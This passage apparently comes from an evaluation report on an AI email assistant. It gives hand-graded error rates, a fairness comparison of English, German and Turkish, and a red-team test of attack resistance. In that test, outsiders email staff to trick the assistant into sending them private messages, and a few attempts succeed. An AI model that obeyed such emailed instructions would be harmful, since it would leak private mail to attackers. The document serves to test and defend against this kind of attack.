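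| Sample | 3,000 requests drawn at random, each from a different email thread and graded by hand |
| Result | 54 answers with a serious error (1.8%) |
| Interval | 1.4% to 2.3% |
| Decision it supports | Staff can use summaries and drafts, but should read each draft before sending it |

| Fairness | |
|---|---|
| Population | The same requests, divided by language |
| Sample | A separate random sample of 1,200 requests in each language |
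| Result | Serious errors in 1.5% of answers in English, 1.7% in German and 5.5% in Turkish |
| Interval | English 1.0% to 2.4%, German 1.1% to 2.6%, Turkish 4.3% to 6.9% |
| Limit | No evidence about dialect, disability or age |
| Decision it supports | English and German are ready, but Turkish is not |

| Attack resistance | |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider who can email any member of staff and wants the assistant to send them private messages. They know the product but can't see its inner workings |
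| Effort | An automated attacker that adapted to the assistant's responses, with 50 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and two specialists who worked for 30 hours each |
| Safeguards | All production safeguards on |
| Result | The automated attacker succeeded in 26 of 2,000 attempts (1.3%) and at least once in 6 of 40 scenarios (15%). The specialists found one further attack, which worked in 8 of 10 repeat trials |
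| Limit | These are the worst failures the testers found. Other attacks may work better, and the rates do not predict how often real attacks will happen |
| Decision it supports | The assistant should not have access to private messages and the power to send email while it is reading an outsider's message |

The joint judgement could read:

The assistant is accurate enough to help staff in English and German, provided they read its drafts. The Turkish version should stay in testing until a new sample shows that its error rate is below 3%. A single successful attack could expose a whole mailbox, so the low rate of ordinary errors does not make up for the attacks that succeeded. The assistant should therefore be unable to open other messages or send anything while it is handling a message from outside the company. The testers have not yet tried to get around this restriction. They should repeat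 the attack test with it in place, and the company should launch the assistant only if they can no longer extract private messages. After launch, the company should check a new sample of ordinary requests each month, and repeat the attack test whenever the model or its safeguards change or someone publishes a new kind of attack.
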